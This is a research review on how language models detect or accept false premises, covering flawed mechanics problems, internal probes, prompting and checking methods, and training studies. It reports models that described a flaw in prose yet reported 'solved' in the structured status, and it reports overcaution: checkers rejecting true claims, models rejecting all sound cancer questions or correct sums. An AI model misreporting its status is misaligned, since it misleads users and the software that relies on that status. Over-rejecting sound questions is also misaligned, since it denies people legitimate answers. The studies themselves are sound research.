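Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not decline the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. All 12 described the flaw but still reported "solved", and 11 of them solved a corrected version of the problem. For the beam, Fable 5.1 pointed out that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it and calculated the answer with the end lifted. An engineer reading this reply would learn about the flaw, so it is a rejection in the ordinary sense, but software that read only the status would miss the flaw. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared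 only in the prose, not even in the explanation in the structured part of the answer.

Other models failed differently. Claude Sonnet 5 made a relevant check in 14 of the 30 flawed problems but drew the wrong conclusion. In the beam problem, it took the gauge reading to confirm that the end had stayed down. Claude Opus 4.8 did not decline 23 problems and described the flaw in only 8 of those replies, 5 of which still gave numbers for the impossible state. A model can also decline a flawed problem without detecting the flaw. The open model GPT-OSS-120B declined 10 flawed problems and 14 sound ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

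AI systems classified these replies and no human checked their work, although numerical comparisons supported the classification of the corrected answers. Eight of the 12 replies came from beam problems like the one above, where it is natural to ignore a faulty gauge.

The available statuses may have contributed, because "cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that has just solved a corrected problem. Yang and Wang therefore replaced it with "flawed" for four models and asked them for the type of defect and a reason. The table compares the two formats.

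| Model | Flawed problems declined, "cannot solve" | Flawed problems declined, "flawed" | Sound problems solved, "cannot solve" | Sound problems solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12/30 | 30/30 | 28/30 | 30/30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9/30 | 30/30 | 24/30 | 19/30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 25/30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0/16 | 15/16 | 11/16 | 7/16 |

The new label may just have let Opus 5 report flaws it was already describing. That can't be the whole explanation for Opus 4.8, which usually hadn't mentioned the flaw. Asking for a type of defect also suggests that there may be one, so the new format probably prompted some extra checking. Three of the models solved fewer sound problems with the new format, mostly because they gave wrong answers rather than because they wrongly rejected the problems as flawed.

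A single run can also be misleading. With the original statuses and the same prompt, Opus 5 declined 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in this one. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or the model's replies varied more than the earlier runs suggested.

### Feasibility questions and full answers

A model might accept an impossible load because it cannot calculate the limit accurately. To test this, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, set beam loads and disk speeds at known distances from the point of collapse or bursting. They measured the distance as

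m = d / c − 1

where d is the load or speed in the problem and c is the physical limit. For example, one beam could withstand a load factor of 1.701, and the problem applied 2.211, so m was about 0.30, or 30% beyond collapse.

Opus 5 accepted 19 of 20 impossible beam problems, although it solved all 20 sound ones. Opus 4.8 declined none of the impossible ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined two. When Yang and Wang asked these three models for the limits separately, their typical errors were at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. Poor calculation therefore probably doesn't explain why they missed the larger violations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol declined every impossible problem, including those only 0.01% beyond the limit, so the strongest models of late 2026 may rarely fail this way.

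The beam problems left two assumptions unstated: that the weaker section sets the limit where two sections of different strength meet, and that the numbers are exact. Some replies used the stronger section, which often made the load possible. When the researchers stated both assumptions, Opus 5 declined 5 of the 20 flawed beams, compared with none in a parallel run with the original text. In 13 of the 15 replies that still accepted the load, the model wrote that the load was infeasible and then reported "solved". Ambiguity may have caused some of the misses, but it cannot explain those 13.

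Opus 5 was much better at rejecting impossible loads and speeds when it had nothing else to calculate. On new designs that stated all the assumptions, it accepted 21 of 40 when it had to give a full answer. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and none of the sound designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected all 20 of its impossible beams, including 6 it had accepted in full answers.

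Like any direct question about a premise, the feasibility question does not show what a model registered while writing a full answer, so the full answers are better evidence. Opus 5 stated the violation in 10 of its 21 accepting replies, and in 5 more it gave a limit that the problem's load or speed exceeded. Gemini's accepting replies mentioned no limit, so it may have missed the flaw in those cases.

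Yang and Wang considered whether models accepted impossible beam problems to avoid discarding valid answers. Only one of the four requested quantities depended on the load, so the other three could still be answered, but a single status had to cover all four. If so, Opus 5 should decline less often when a problem asks for more valid quantities. Instead, it declined 14 of 20 impossible problems when asked only for the invalid quantity and 18 of 20 when also asked for three valid ones.

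The reply format also had an inconsistent effect. On the original beams, Opus 5 declined 3 of 20 under the ordinary instructions. It declined 10 when told to decline if any quantity had no valid value, and 14 when each quantity had its own status. On the new designs, separate statuses led to four more rejections for beams but fewer for disks.

### Signs of a flaw inside the model

Many replies to false-premise questions show no sign of the flaw, so researchers also look at the models' internal activity. On CREPE, Wagner's trained probes had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 using the words alone. A simpler method scored 0.74 to 0.78. It takes the difference between the model's average activity on questions with and without false premises, then scores a new question by how far its activity lies in that direction.

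A score of 0.75 is well above chance, but a method with that score would make a poor filter. If the method's scores for false-premise and sound questions follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the false-premise questions would also flag about 17% of the sound ones. In CREPE, where about a quarter of the questions have a false premise, roughly half of the flagged questions would be sound.

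Several things could explain the weak signal. The probes cannot rely on differences in source and style, as they could on SelfAware. Some false premises concern specialized facts that these models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, may never have learned. People can also disagree about what a question presupposes. And Wagner's probes read activity only at the end of the question, so they could have missed information elsewhere.

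The information the probes did find had little visible effect on how confidently the models answered. The probabilities the models gave to the words of their own answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing. This is consistent with models registering some flaws and answering anyway. But Wagner did not alter the internal signal to see whether the replies changed, so the models may not have used it.

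### Familiar names and attention heads

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, intervened in the activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke this activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how features strengthen or suppress one another. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin played, the model replied that it could not find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about him with "pickleball".

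The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in a conversation with a user. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, so the model answers "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan. To test this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

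The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

The "can't answer" features also become active when the model questions a user's premise. A false-premise question about famous people might therefore suppress the features that would otherwise lead the model to object. For example, the question about when Lasker took the title from Capablanca contains two familiar names, even though the claim connecting them is false. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this kind of question, but their account fits the finding that some small models abstain on invented names largely because the names are unfamiliar.

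*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar signals. Altering them could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew or invent details about things it didn't. The researchers first found the signals in a version of the model without chat training, so post-training probably linked refusal to a form of recognition the model already had.

However, the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to affect a reply. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

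A false detail in a question may also interfere with a fact the model has stored. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested two Llama 2 models only on facts they had stated correctly when asked directly. For example, a model that had correctly dated Einstein's Nobel Prize to 1921 might be asked why he received the 1920 prize. On questions about films, the larger model mentioned the true fact only 24.3% of the time.

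To find the source of the interference, the researchers replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and recorded the output of every attention head. They then ran the original question, substituting one head's recorded output at a time. If this made the true fact more likely, that head had been contributing to the error. A few heads in the first half of the model had much larger effects than the rest. They drew mostly on the words near the false detail and little on the link between that detail and the subject. Disabling five such heads raised the smaller model's accuracy on the film questions from 46.5% to 77.7%, but disabling five random heads had almost no effect.

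These heads clearly contributed to the errors, but they might carry any detail from the question, true or false, rather than deal specifically with false premises. Without that detail, a model may be more likely to give the fact it has stored, and Yuan and colleagues counted a reply as correct whenever it contained the true fact. Measuring how the same heads affect answers to questions with true details would help settle this.

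### Cooperation or failure to detect

The pragmatic explanation is that models go along with false premises as cooperative speakers do, a habit they could learn from human text and post-training. On this view, a model may register a false premise and still answer because it has learned to treat correction as unnecessary or unwelcome.

Accommodation in the usual sense explains only part of this behavior. *Let's CONFER* (2025) describes it as a listener accepting a presupposed fact they didn't already know. That fits a model that accepts Jones's price of $3, since nothing in the problem contradicts it. But a model that knows Capablanca beat Lasker has knowledge that contradicts the reversed question. To explain why it would answer anyway, the pragmatic account also needs to include a tendency to avoid disagreement or let mistakes pass.

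There is some evidence that models notice a flaw and answer anyway. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that went along with illogical medical requests, and attributes this to excessive agreeableness. In the image conversations of *FPCO-Dialog*, models often left false claims about an object's location uncorrected, perhaps because the location was not central to the question. A cooperative speaker might do the same. But it may also be harder to judge where an object is than what it is, so the models may have missed the errors.

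One way to separate these explanations would be to keep the question the same but change the surrounding prompt so that a cooperative answer would point out the flaw. The prompt could say that the premise came from an unreliable search result, or that the user wants mistakes corrected. A model that had registered the flaws but answered anyway should then reject more of the flawed questions without rejecting many more sound ones. A model that had not registered them should either answer as before or start rejecting sound questions too.

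Researchers could also vary whether the mistake matters. If someone asks how tall the Eiffel Tower in Lyon is, the wrong city does not affect the answer, but it does if they ask how to walk there from Lyon station. A cooperative speaker might let the mistake pass in the first case and should correct it in the second. A model that missed the mistake would probably treat both questions the same way. But the second question might make the mistake easier to notice, so researchers would need to measure separately whether the model noticed it.

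The model's internal activity could provide that measure. If the signal of a flaw were as strong when the model accepted a flawed premise as when it rejected one, the failure would probably come after detection. If the signal were weaker when the model accepted the premise, that would suggest the problem was in detection itself. Researchers would then need to strengthen the signal and see whether the model began to object, because a signal that a probe can read may have no effect on the reply.

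## Prompts and checking steps that make models question premises

If a model can spot a false premise but usually answers anyway, telling it to check might fix the problem. Such an instruction helped models identify far more of the flaws in the self-contradictory maths problems described earlier, but the researchers did not test it on sound problems. In studies that test both kinds of question, methods for catching more false premises usually also make models challenge more true ones.

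The main methods leave the model's weights unchanged. They change the prompt, split the task into steps or supply evidence.

### Extracting and checking presuppositions

In the usual procedure, a model extracts a question's presuppositions, checks each one, and then answers or corrects the question. Wang and colleagues trace this procedure to *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021).

Suppose someone writes that their uncle has colorectal cancer and believes he will have to wear a colostomy bag forever. They ask for advice on managing social situations with a permanent colostomy. A model might extract and check three presuppositions:

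| Presupposition | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The uncle has colorectal cancer. | Only the family can confirm this, so the model should accept it. |
| Colorectal cancer always leads to a permanent colostomy. | False, because surgeons can often reconnect the bowel. |
| Some things make social life with a colostomy easier. | True |

A final prompt then includes the false presupposition and an instruction to correct it and answer on that basis. A good reply would say that many patients don't need a permanent bag, and might still give advice for a temporary one. If all three presuppositions had passed the check, the instruction would have been to answer directly.

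Extracting presuppositions can be difficult. *Pregnant Questions* (2023), which examines questions about maternal health, notes that some assumptions are clear from a question's wording, while others take medical knowledge or experience to recognize. Longer lists of presuppositions also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts each true presupposition 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept every presupposition of a question with three true ones only 73% of the time (0.9³).

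Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, have the model turn the question into a statement and then list its assumptions. In their tests on five models, retrieved evidence improved the results, and checking the assumptions separately improved them further. PreWoMe, a 2023 method, replaces true-or-false verdicts with written feedback on the question and a plan for answering it.

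Simpler methods do not use the list. One is a plain warning that instructs the model to look for errors in the question, point out any it finds and otherwise answer normally. Another starts with a yes-or-no check for false assumptions in the question, and the result determines the next prompt.

Developers can also have software write the warning. A program called GEPA tries a prompt on sample questions, has a model read feedback on the replies and suggest changes, and keeps the versions that score best. If the sample contains only false-premise questions, the score does not penalize a prompt that makes the model object to everything.

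### Cancer-Myth

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with 25 real questions from the website of CancerCare, which supports cancer patients. Three cancer physicians rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers 4.13 out of 5 on average, and answers by licensed social workers 3.20. But the physicians noticed that the models often left patients' misconceptions uncorrected.

The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer treatment. In separate runs, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote and answered patients' questions based on these myths. The researchers kept the questions whose false premise a model had failed to notice. Physicians then reviewed 888 of these questions and approved 585 for the benchmark. They found no false premise in another 150, which became a control set.

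GPT-5 fully corrected 42.1% of the false presuppositions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0%. Models did especially badly when a patient assumed that no treatment was available or that a side effect was inevitable. These scores don't show how often the models miss misconceptions in general, because each question was one that an earlier model had already failed. Some of the questions are also debatable. In one, a family has chosen palliative care for a woman with ovarian cancer "since there's not much that can be done". Two of the three physicians did not think this question clearly contained a false presupposition.

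The researchers then used GEPA to write a cautionary prompt, with ten examples from each of seven medical datasets, including the false-premise and sound questions. They also tested MDAgents, a system in which copies of a model discuss a case as a medical team, with and without an extra agent that checks for false presuppositions.

| System | False premises corrected | Sound questions judged correctly | Medical exam questions (MedQA) |
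|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, optimized prompt | 68% | 59% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, optimized prompt | 88% | 68% | 85% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents | 2% | 90% | 89% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents, monitoring agent | 81% | 35% | 86% |

Zhu and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the optimized prompt raised performance on false-premise questions to 80%, but made models wrongly identify false presuppositions in 41% of sound questions and caused an average relative loss of 10% on other medical tests. These figures come from more than one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 88% on false-premise questions and misjudged 32% of the sound ones. GPT-4o corrected only 68% of the false premises and misjudged 41% of the sound questions.

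The prompt seems to have made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to object but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its d' rose only from about 1.5 to 1.6, while GPT-4o's rose from about 0 to 0.7. These estimates are rough because a false premise counted as caught only if the model fully corrected it.

The sound questions are unusually hard because the models that wrote them were meant to include a false presupposition. In one, the parent of a three-year-old with a rare eye cancer asks how to prepare him for surgery to remove the eye. The intended misconception was that surgery is the only treatment, but the physicians ruled the question sound because the family had already planned the operation. Mentioning other treatments here is an understandable mistake, so the 41% probably overstates how often the model would object to ordinary questions. The losses on exam questions are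 harder to excuse because those tests were not built around misconceptions.

### The trade-off on four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested whether this trade-off also appears with other methods and subjects. They used Cancer-Myth, the search queries in (QA)², the altered facts in Syn-QA² and the Reddit questions in *CREPE* (2022). They ran Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Each model answered with no outside evidence, with the four most relevant passages and with all available passages. Gemini 3 Flash also answered with web search.

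Gemini 3 Flash graded every reply on the 1-to-5 scale described earlier, where 5 is best. Its grades agreed well with those of three human graders on samples from three of the benchmarks. This comparison left out Cancer-Myth because grading it takes medical expertise.

To estimate how each method would perform in everyday use, the researchers combined the two averages:

weighted score = P_F V_F + (1 − P_F) V_T

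V_F is the average score on false-premise questions, V_T is the average on sound ones, and P_F is the share of users' questions that have a false premise, estimated at 0.13. The table applies this formula to Gemini 3 Flash's replies on Cancer-Myth when it had no outside evidence.

| Method | False-premise questions (V_F) | Sound questions (V_T) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
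| Plain warning | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| Yes-or-no check | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt optimized on false-premise questions | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Prompt optimized on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Extraction and checking | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |

Wang and colleagues found that methods that beat direct answering on false-premise questions almost always did worse than direct answering on sound ones. They concluded that direct answering had the best weighted score.

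Direct answering does well partly because sound questions make up 87% of the score, and a reply to one can get a 5 just by not challenging the premise, even if the answer is wrong. A model that never questioned a premise would score 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 5 = 4.48, close to the 4.63 for direct answering.

The prompt optimized on both kinds of question is an encouraging exception to the general conclusion. It raised the score on false-premise questions by 0.82 and lowered the score on sound ones by only 0.11. Its weighted score was still about the same as that of direct answering, since a difference of 0.02 means little with 100 questions of each kind.

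The gains on false-premise questions and the losses on sound ones varied greatly. On Syn-QA², extracting and checking presuppositions without outside evidence raised Llama 3 8B's share of top scores from 55% to 76% on false-premise questions but cut it from 55% to 2% on sound ones. On (QA)², PreWoMe raised the share for Gemini 3 Flash, which had all the passages, from 85% to 92% on false-premise questions and lowered it from 99% to 96% on sound ones. Disabling the attention heads linked to false-premise errors hardly changed the open models' replies on Cancer-Myth.

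Evidence from web search sometimes helped a model handle false premises without making it reject more sound questions. When Gemini 3 Flash answered Syn-QA² questions directly, search raised its share of top scores on false-premise questions from 76% to 89%, while it still rejected about 8% of the sound ones outright. On Cancer-Myth, the share for direct answers stayed at 29% with search. One Syn-QA² question is about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe, and any search for the two names would expose the mistake. But a search for advice on living with a permanent colostomy would probably return plenty of it, and might never turn up the fact that many patients don't need one.

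Search was more useful on Cancer-Myth when the prompt already encouraged objections. With the prompt optimized only on false-premise questions, search raised the share of top scores on sound questions from 21% to 62% and lowered the share on false-premise questions only from 97% to 91%.

### Why checkers reject true premises

Wang and colleagues tested the checking step on its own to find the source of the trade-off. They gave each model a correct list of presuppositions, so extraction errors could not affect the result, and asked it whether each presupposition was true or false.

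| Model and evidence | False medical claims | True medical claims | False claims in Syn-QA² | True claims in Syn-QA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 93.0% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none, with reasoning | 98.0% | 21.6% | 92.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96.0% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 97.0% | 22.4% | 96.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94.0% | 42.2% | 95.0% | 44.3% |
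| OLMo 3 7B, none | 100.0% | 17.2% | 96.3% | 15.0% |

Each figure is the share of claims that a model judged correctly. A checker that called everything false would score 100% on false claims and 0% on true ones, and OLMo 3 7B's scores were close to that. A version of Llama trained for medicine accepted only 31% of the true medical claims.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject claims they cannot verify. The instructions may have contributed, because they specified a one-word verdict of "true" or "false", with no option for uncertainty. A single wrong "false" was then enough for the whole question to be described as flawed in the final prompt. It might help to allow a third verdict, "cannot tell", and to correct only claims that the evidence contradicts, but the study did not test this.

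Some of the supposedly true medical claims may also be false as written. In one question, an oncologist strongly recommended that a pregnant woman with breast cancer end her pregnancy. The person who listed the presuppositions turned this into the general claim that terminating a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. A checker could reasonably reject that claim, even though the question is sound. The 32.8% therefore probably understates how well Gemini 3 Flash judges medical facts. Another weakness of the procedure is that turning one patient's circumstances into a general rule can create a false premise that the question didn't have.

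Syn-QA² largely avoids this problem because its claims come from a database of facts. Even so, the four small models accepted only 9% to 26% of its true claims when they were not given passages.

This tendency to reject can vary within a single model, depending on the test and the evidence provided. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 26% of the true claims in Syn-QA², but in the yes-or-no check on CREPE it answered 97% of the sound questions without challenging them. Adding the four most relevant passages cut the CREPE figure to 8%, so the evidence seems to have made the model more likely to object.

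Wagner argues that systems should decide when to abstain by using both the model's confidence in its answer and a separate estimate of whether the question can be answered. In Wagner's tests, this worked better than a single confidence threshold.

### How common false premises are

The estimate that 13% of questions have a false premise comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues drew random messages that ended with a question mark, and one researcher labelled them until 100 had a clear label. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%.

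The labels are also uncertain. A second person agreed with 85% of them, but two people who each randomly labelled 13% of the questions as flawed would agree on about 77%. The researchers discarded questions they could not judge, including some that required expert knowledge. That may have lowered the estimate, because people are probably more likely to make false assumptions about subjects they know little about.

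Other sources give higher figures. *CREPE* reports that 25% of the forum questions its annotators examined had false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the share may also be higher in fields such as medicine and law, and recommend estimating it separately for each field. Their own weighted score for Cancer-Myth combines medical questions with a rate from general conversations.

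### When missing a false premise is worse

The weighted score counts a lost point the same on either kind of question. But a patient who wrongly believes that nothing can be done may give up treatment, while an unnecessary objection to a sound question may only waste time.

Suppose a point on a false-premise question matters k times as much as a point on a sound one. A method then beats direct answering if

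k > ((1 − P_F) × points lost on sound questions) / (P_F × points gained on false-premise questions)

In the Gemini 3 Flash results above, PreWoMe gains 2.33 points on false-premise questions and loses 1.36 on sound ones. When 13% of questions have false premises (P_F = 0.13), it beats direct answering if k is above about 3.9. Extraction and checking gains 1.11 points and loses 1.13, so it beats direct answering only if k is above about 6.8. If 25% of questions had false premises, these thresholds would fall to about 1.8 and 3.1.

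The prompt optimized on both kinds of question is ahead once k reaches 0.9, so it is slightly ahead when the two errors count equally (k = 1). It stays ahead of every other method in the table until k reaches about 5.5, after which PreWoMe does better.

These thresholds apply to one model and one set of unusually difficult questions. Four of the five models in the study were small, and Gemini 3 Flash is not among the strongest models of late 2026. A model with a more accurate checking step would lose fewer points on sound questions, which would lower the thresholds. Objecting to a sound question can also be harmful, for example if it leads a patient to doubt a treatment their doctor rightly recommended.

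## Whether training to question premises carries over

A model told to check premises usually catches more false ones but handles sound questions worse. Training changes the model's weights, so it could in principle teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart. It could also teach a habit, such as objecting whenever a question has a certain form.

These outcomes look alike on questions similar to the training examples, so telling them apart requires testing the model on different questions. Suppose a model learns to reject "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" If it has learned to question premises in general, it should also reject false premises in other wordings and on other subjects, such as chess titles or cancer treatment. It should detect other kinds of flaw, such as a maths problem that leaves out a necessary number. It should also still answer questions whose premises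 are true, such as when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

### FalseQA

In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) began with models that accepted false premises they could reject when asked directly. GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge and only needed examples of how to use it.

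Twenty people wrote 2,365 false-premise questions for the researchers, then wrote a sound version of each by changing as little as possible to make the premise true. For example, a request to list software developed by Edison became a request to list software developed by Bill Gates. The researchers trained models on 1,187 of these pairs and tested them on 687 others, as well as on ordinary science questions from another collection. The table gives the results for MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. The figures for sound versions are calculated from the precision the researchers report.

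| Training | False-premise questions rejected | Sound versions rejected | Science questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | about 1% | 0.0% |
| FalseQA pairs | 88.8% | about 15% | 12.6% |
| FalseQA pairs and science questions | 85.6% | about 12% | 1.4% |

Training on the pairs alone made the model reject about one in eight science questions, although half of its training questions were sound. The same writers had made those sound questions by editing trick questions, and the science questions did not resemble them. Mixing some science questions into the training nearly eliminated the false rejections and restored most of the quality of the model's science answers, which had fallen sharply.

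This is weak evidence of a general ability. The added science questions came from the same collection as those in the test, so the model could have learned that questions in this style are never flawed. The false-premise questions in training and in the test also came from the same writers and covered the same eight types of error.

The recipe can fail badly without suitable sound examples. Wang and colleagues later applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, using false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth. They had no reference answers for the sound cancer questions, so all their sound examples were science questions from the collection that Hu and colleagues had used. The trained model fully corrected 62% of the false premises about cancer, up from 1%. But it rejected all 100 sound cancer questions, none of which it had challenged before training. Every cancer question in the training data was flawed, so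 the model could do well by rejecting any question about cancer.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on CREPE, where the sound and flawed questions come from the same forum. After this training, it still answered 92% of the sound questions without challenging them, but it fully corrected only 13% of the false premises, down from 20%. The model could no longer use subject and style to identify which questions to reject. Many of the false premises also concern specialized facts, and examples of rejection cannot supply facts that a small model lacks.

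### How Tülu 3 learned to deny true facts

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Its post-training data include about 11,000 examples meant to make it push back against users. In roughly 250 of these, the response rejects a question that credits someone with an invention they didn't make, like the one about James Watt and the airplane. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he had not invented it.

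Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's post-training data, so the researchers could look for the causes of such failures. Their tool, TURF, first has a language model list ten features of every training question and ten of every reply, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". It then groups similar question features. For a bad reply, one model lists the reply's features without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the features most responsible for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of the training replies and counts how often each question feature accompanies them. The failed question's feature with the highest count is the likely trigger.

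For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a user only asked a question in formal language. Formal vocabulary appeared in 831 of the 1,000 closest matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding examples.

Such counts show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested the cause of the false denials by retraining the model with different numbers of false-invention examples. Removing these examples reduced the denials of true inventions, as did keeping them and adding correctly answered questions about true inventions. In all these versions, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions. Removing the rest of the examples that taught the model to push back also lowered its general tendency to deny true facts, so that tendency did not come from the 250 false-invention examples alone.

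Adding true cases works because the wording no longer predicts the right reply, so the model has to use something else, such as what it knows about Watt and Franklin. But the researchers tested this on invention questions, so the result does not show whether the model became better at noticing other false premises.

Another result suggests that the denials depended on the question being asked on its own. Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were examples of rejection. If training had made the model question premises in general, such examples should have made it object more.

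Murray and colleagues followed several other narrow habits, such as giving very short answers in Malay, through two further stages of post-training. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers also measured habits in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had learned them, and the smallest showed them most consistently.

### Searching commercial models for misplaced habits

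Murray and colleagues also built a program called SURF to look for such habits in commercial models. It combines up to five features, such as a subject and a style of wording, and has a language model write prompts that fit them. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows a chosen fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. The program then favours the features that led to the highest-scoring replies and repeats the process.

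When the search for wrongful contradiction ended, the researchers checked the top 75 results for each model. The share that were real failures was 85% for Tülu 3, 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search ran for many rounds and kept only the worst results, so these shares are not everyday error rates. They show that such failures exist and give a rough idea of how easily this search can find them. Tülu 3's faults may have been easier to find because the search used features taken from that model's own training data.

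The failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded leading prompts from their searches 20 times each and collected 100 replies to every version. The models generally failed tens of percent of the time, and rewording lowered the rate only slightly.

One failure involves simple sums. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The researchers asked about another sum in many different ways, 20 times each:

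| Question | Replies that said no |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? (just checking) | 85% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |

"Is it correct" and "Is it true" mean the same thing here, so difficulty with arithmetic cannot explain the difference. The wording matters, but Murray and colleagues found no simple rule for which wordings cause the error. They also could not trace the error's source, because Anthropic has not released the training data.

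Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accounted for most of Anthropic's rise on BullshitBench, wrongly rejected many simple sums too. The same training may not have caused both results, but a model that is good at rejecting nonsense can evidently still reject obvious truths.

Misplaced habits can also make a model miss what a user needs. A parent wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking their son in his room while his friend was crying. The model called the message an "amusing little riddle" and answered that the boy was a donkey. The request was sound, but the model pattern-matched it to riddles as a type of task, rather than to a particular riddle. The full instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products made such failures much rarer but did not eliminate them.

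### From false questions to missing images

Training on one kind of flaw may not help with another, even when a good reply to both is to decline. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and often do so even when the image is blank or unrelated to the question. For example, a model given only a black rectangle might describe where the colon is most prominent in an X-ray.

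The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several kinds of example. One set came from LRV-Instruction, an existing collection that includes false premises about valid images, such as questions about objects that are not in them. Another set paired valid images with unanswerable questions. The table shows how often each version of the model answered as if an invalid image supported the question, and how often it declined to answer a question about a valid image.

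| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| False premises about valid images | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |
| Valid and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
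| Valid images and all three invalid kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

After training on false premises, the model answered questions about 73.9% of the invalid images, up from 44.7% before. Practice at answering seems to have made it worse, since training on valid images alone raised the figure to 96.4%. The examples of rejection probably didn't contribute to the harm and may have limited it slightly.

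Even training the model to decline blank images did not teach it to decline wrong ones. Training did carry over to some extent between similar flaws. Training on wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray, also taught the model to decline images from other fields. Training on images from other fields carried over less well to wrong images from the same field, perhaps because a model can reject a photograph of a building in place of an X-ray without looking closely.

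Declining to answer carried over much better to new subjects. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on nine of ten fields, such as chest X-rays and documents, and tested each model on the field left out. These models answered questions about 9.0% of the invalid images on average, nearly the same as the 8.5% for a model trained on all ten fields.

In the final row of the table, the model also wrongly declined more than a fifth of the valid images, although this varied considerably between training runs. For wrong images from the same field, d' fell from about 2.5 to 1.7, so the model declined more of them mainly because it had become more likely to decline in general. It clearly became better at recognizing blank images. These estimates are rough because the untrained model declined only 8 of 500 valid images.

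### Rewarding a model for rejecting flawed claims

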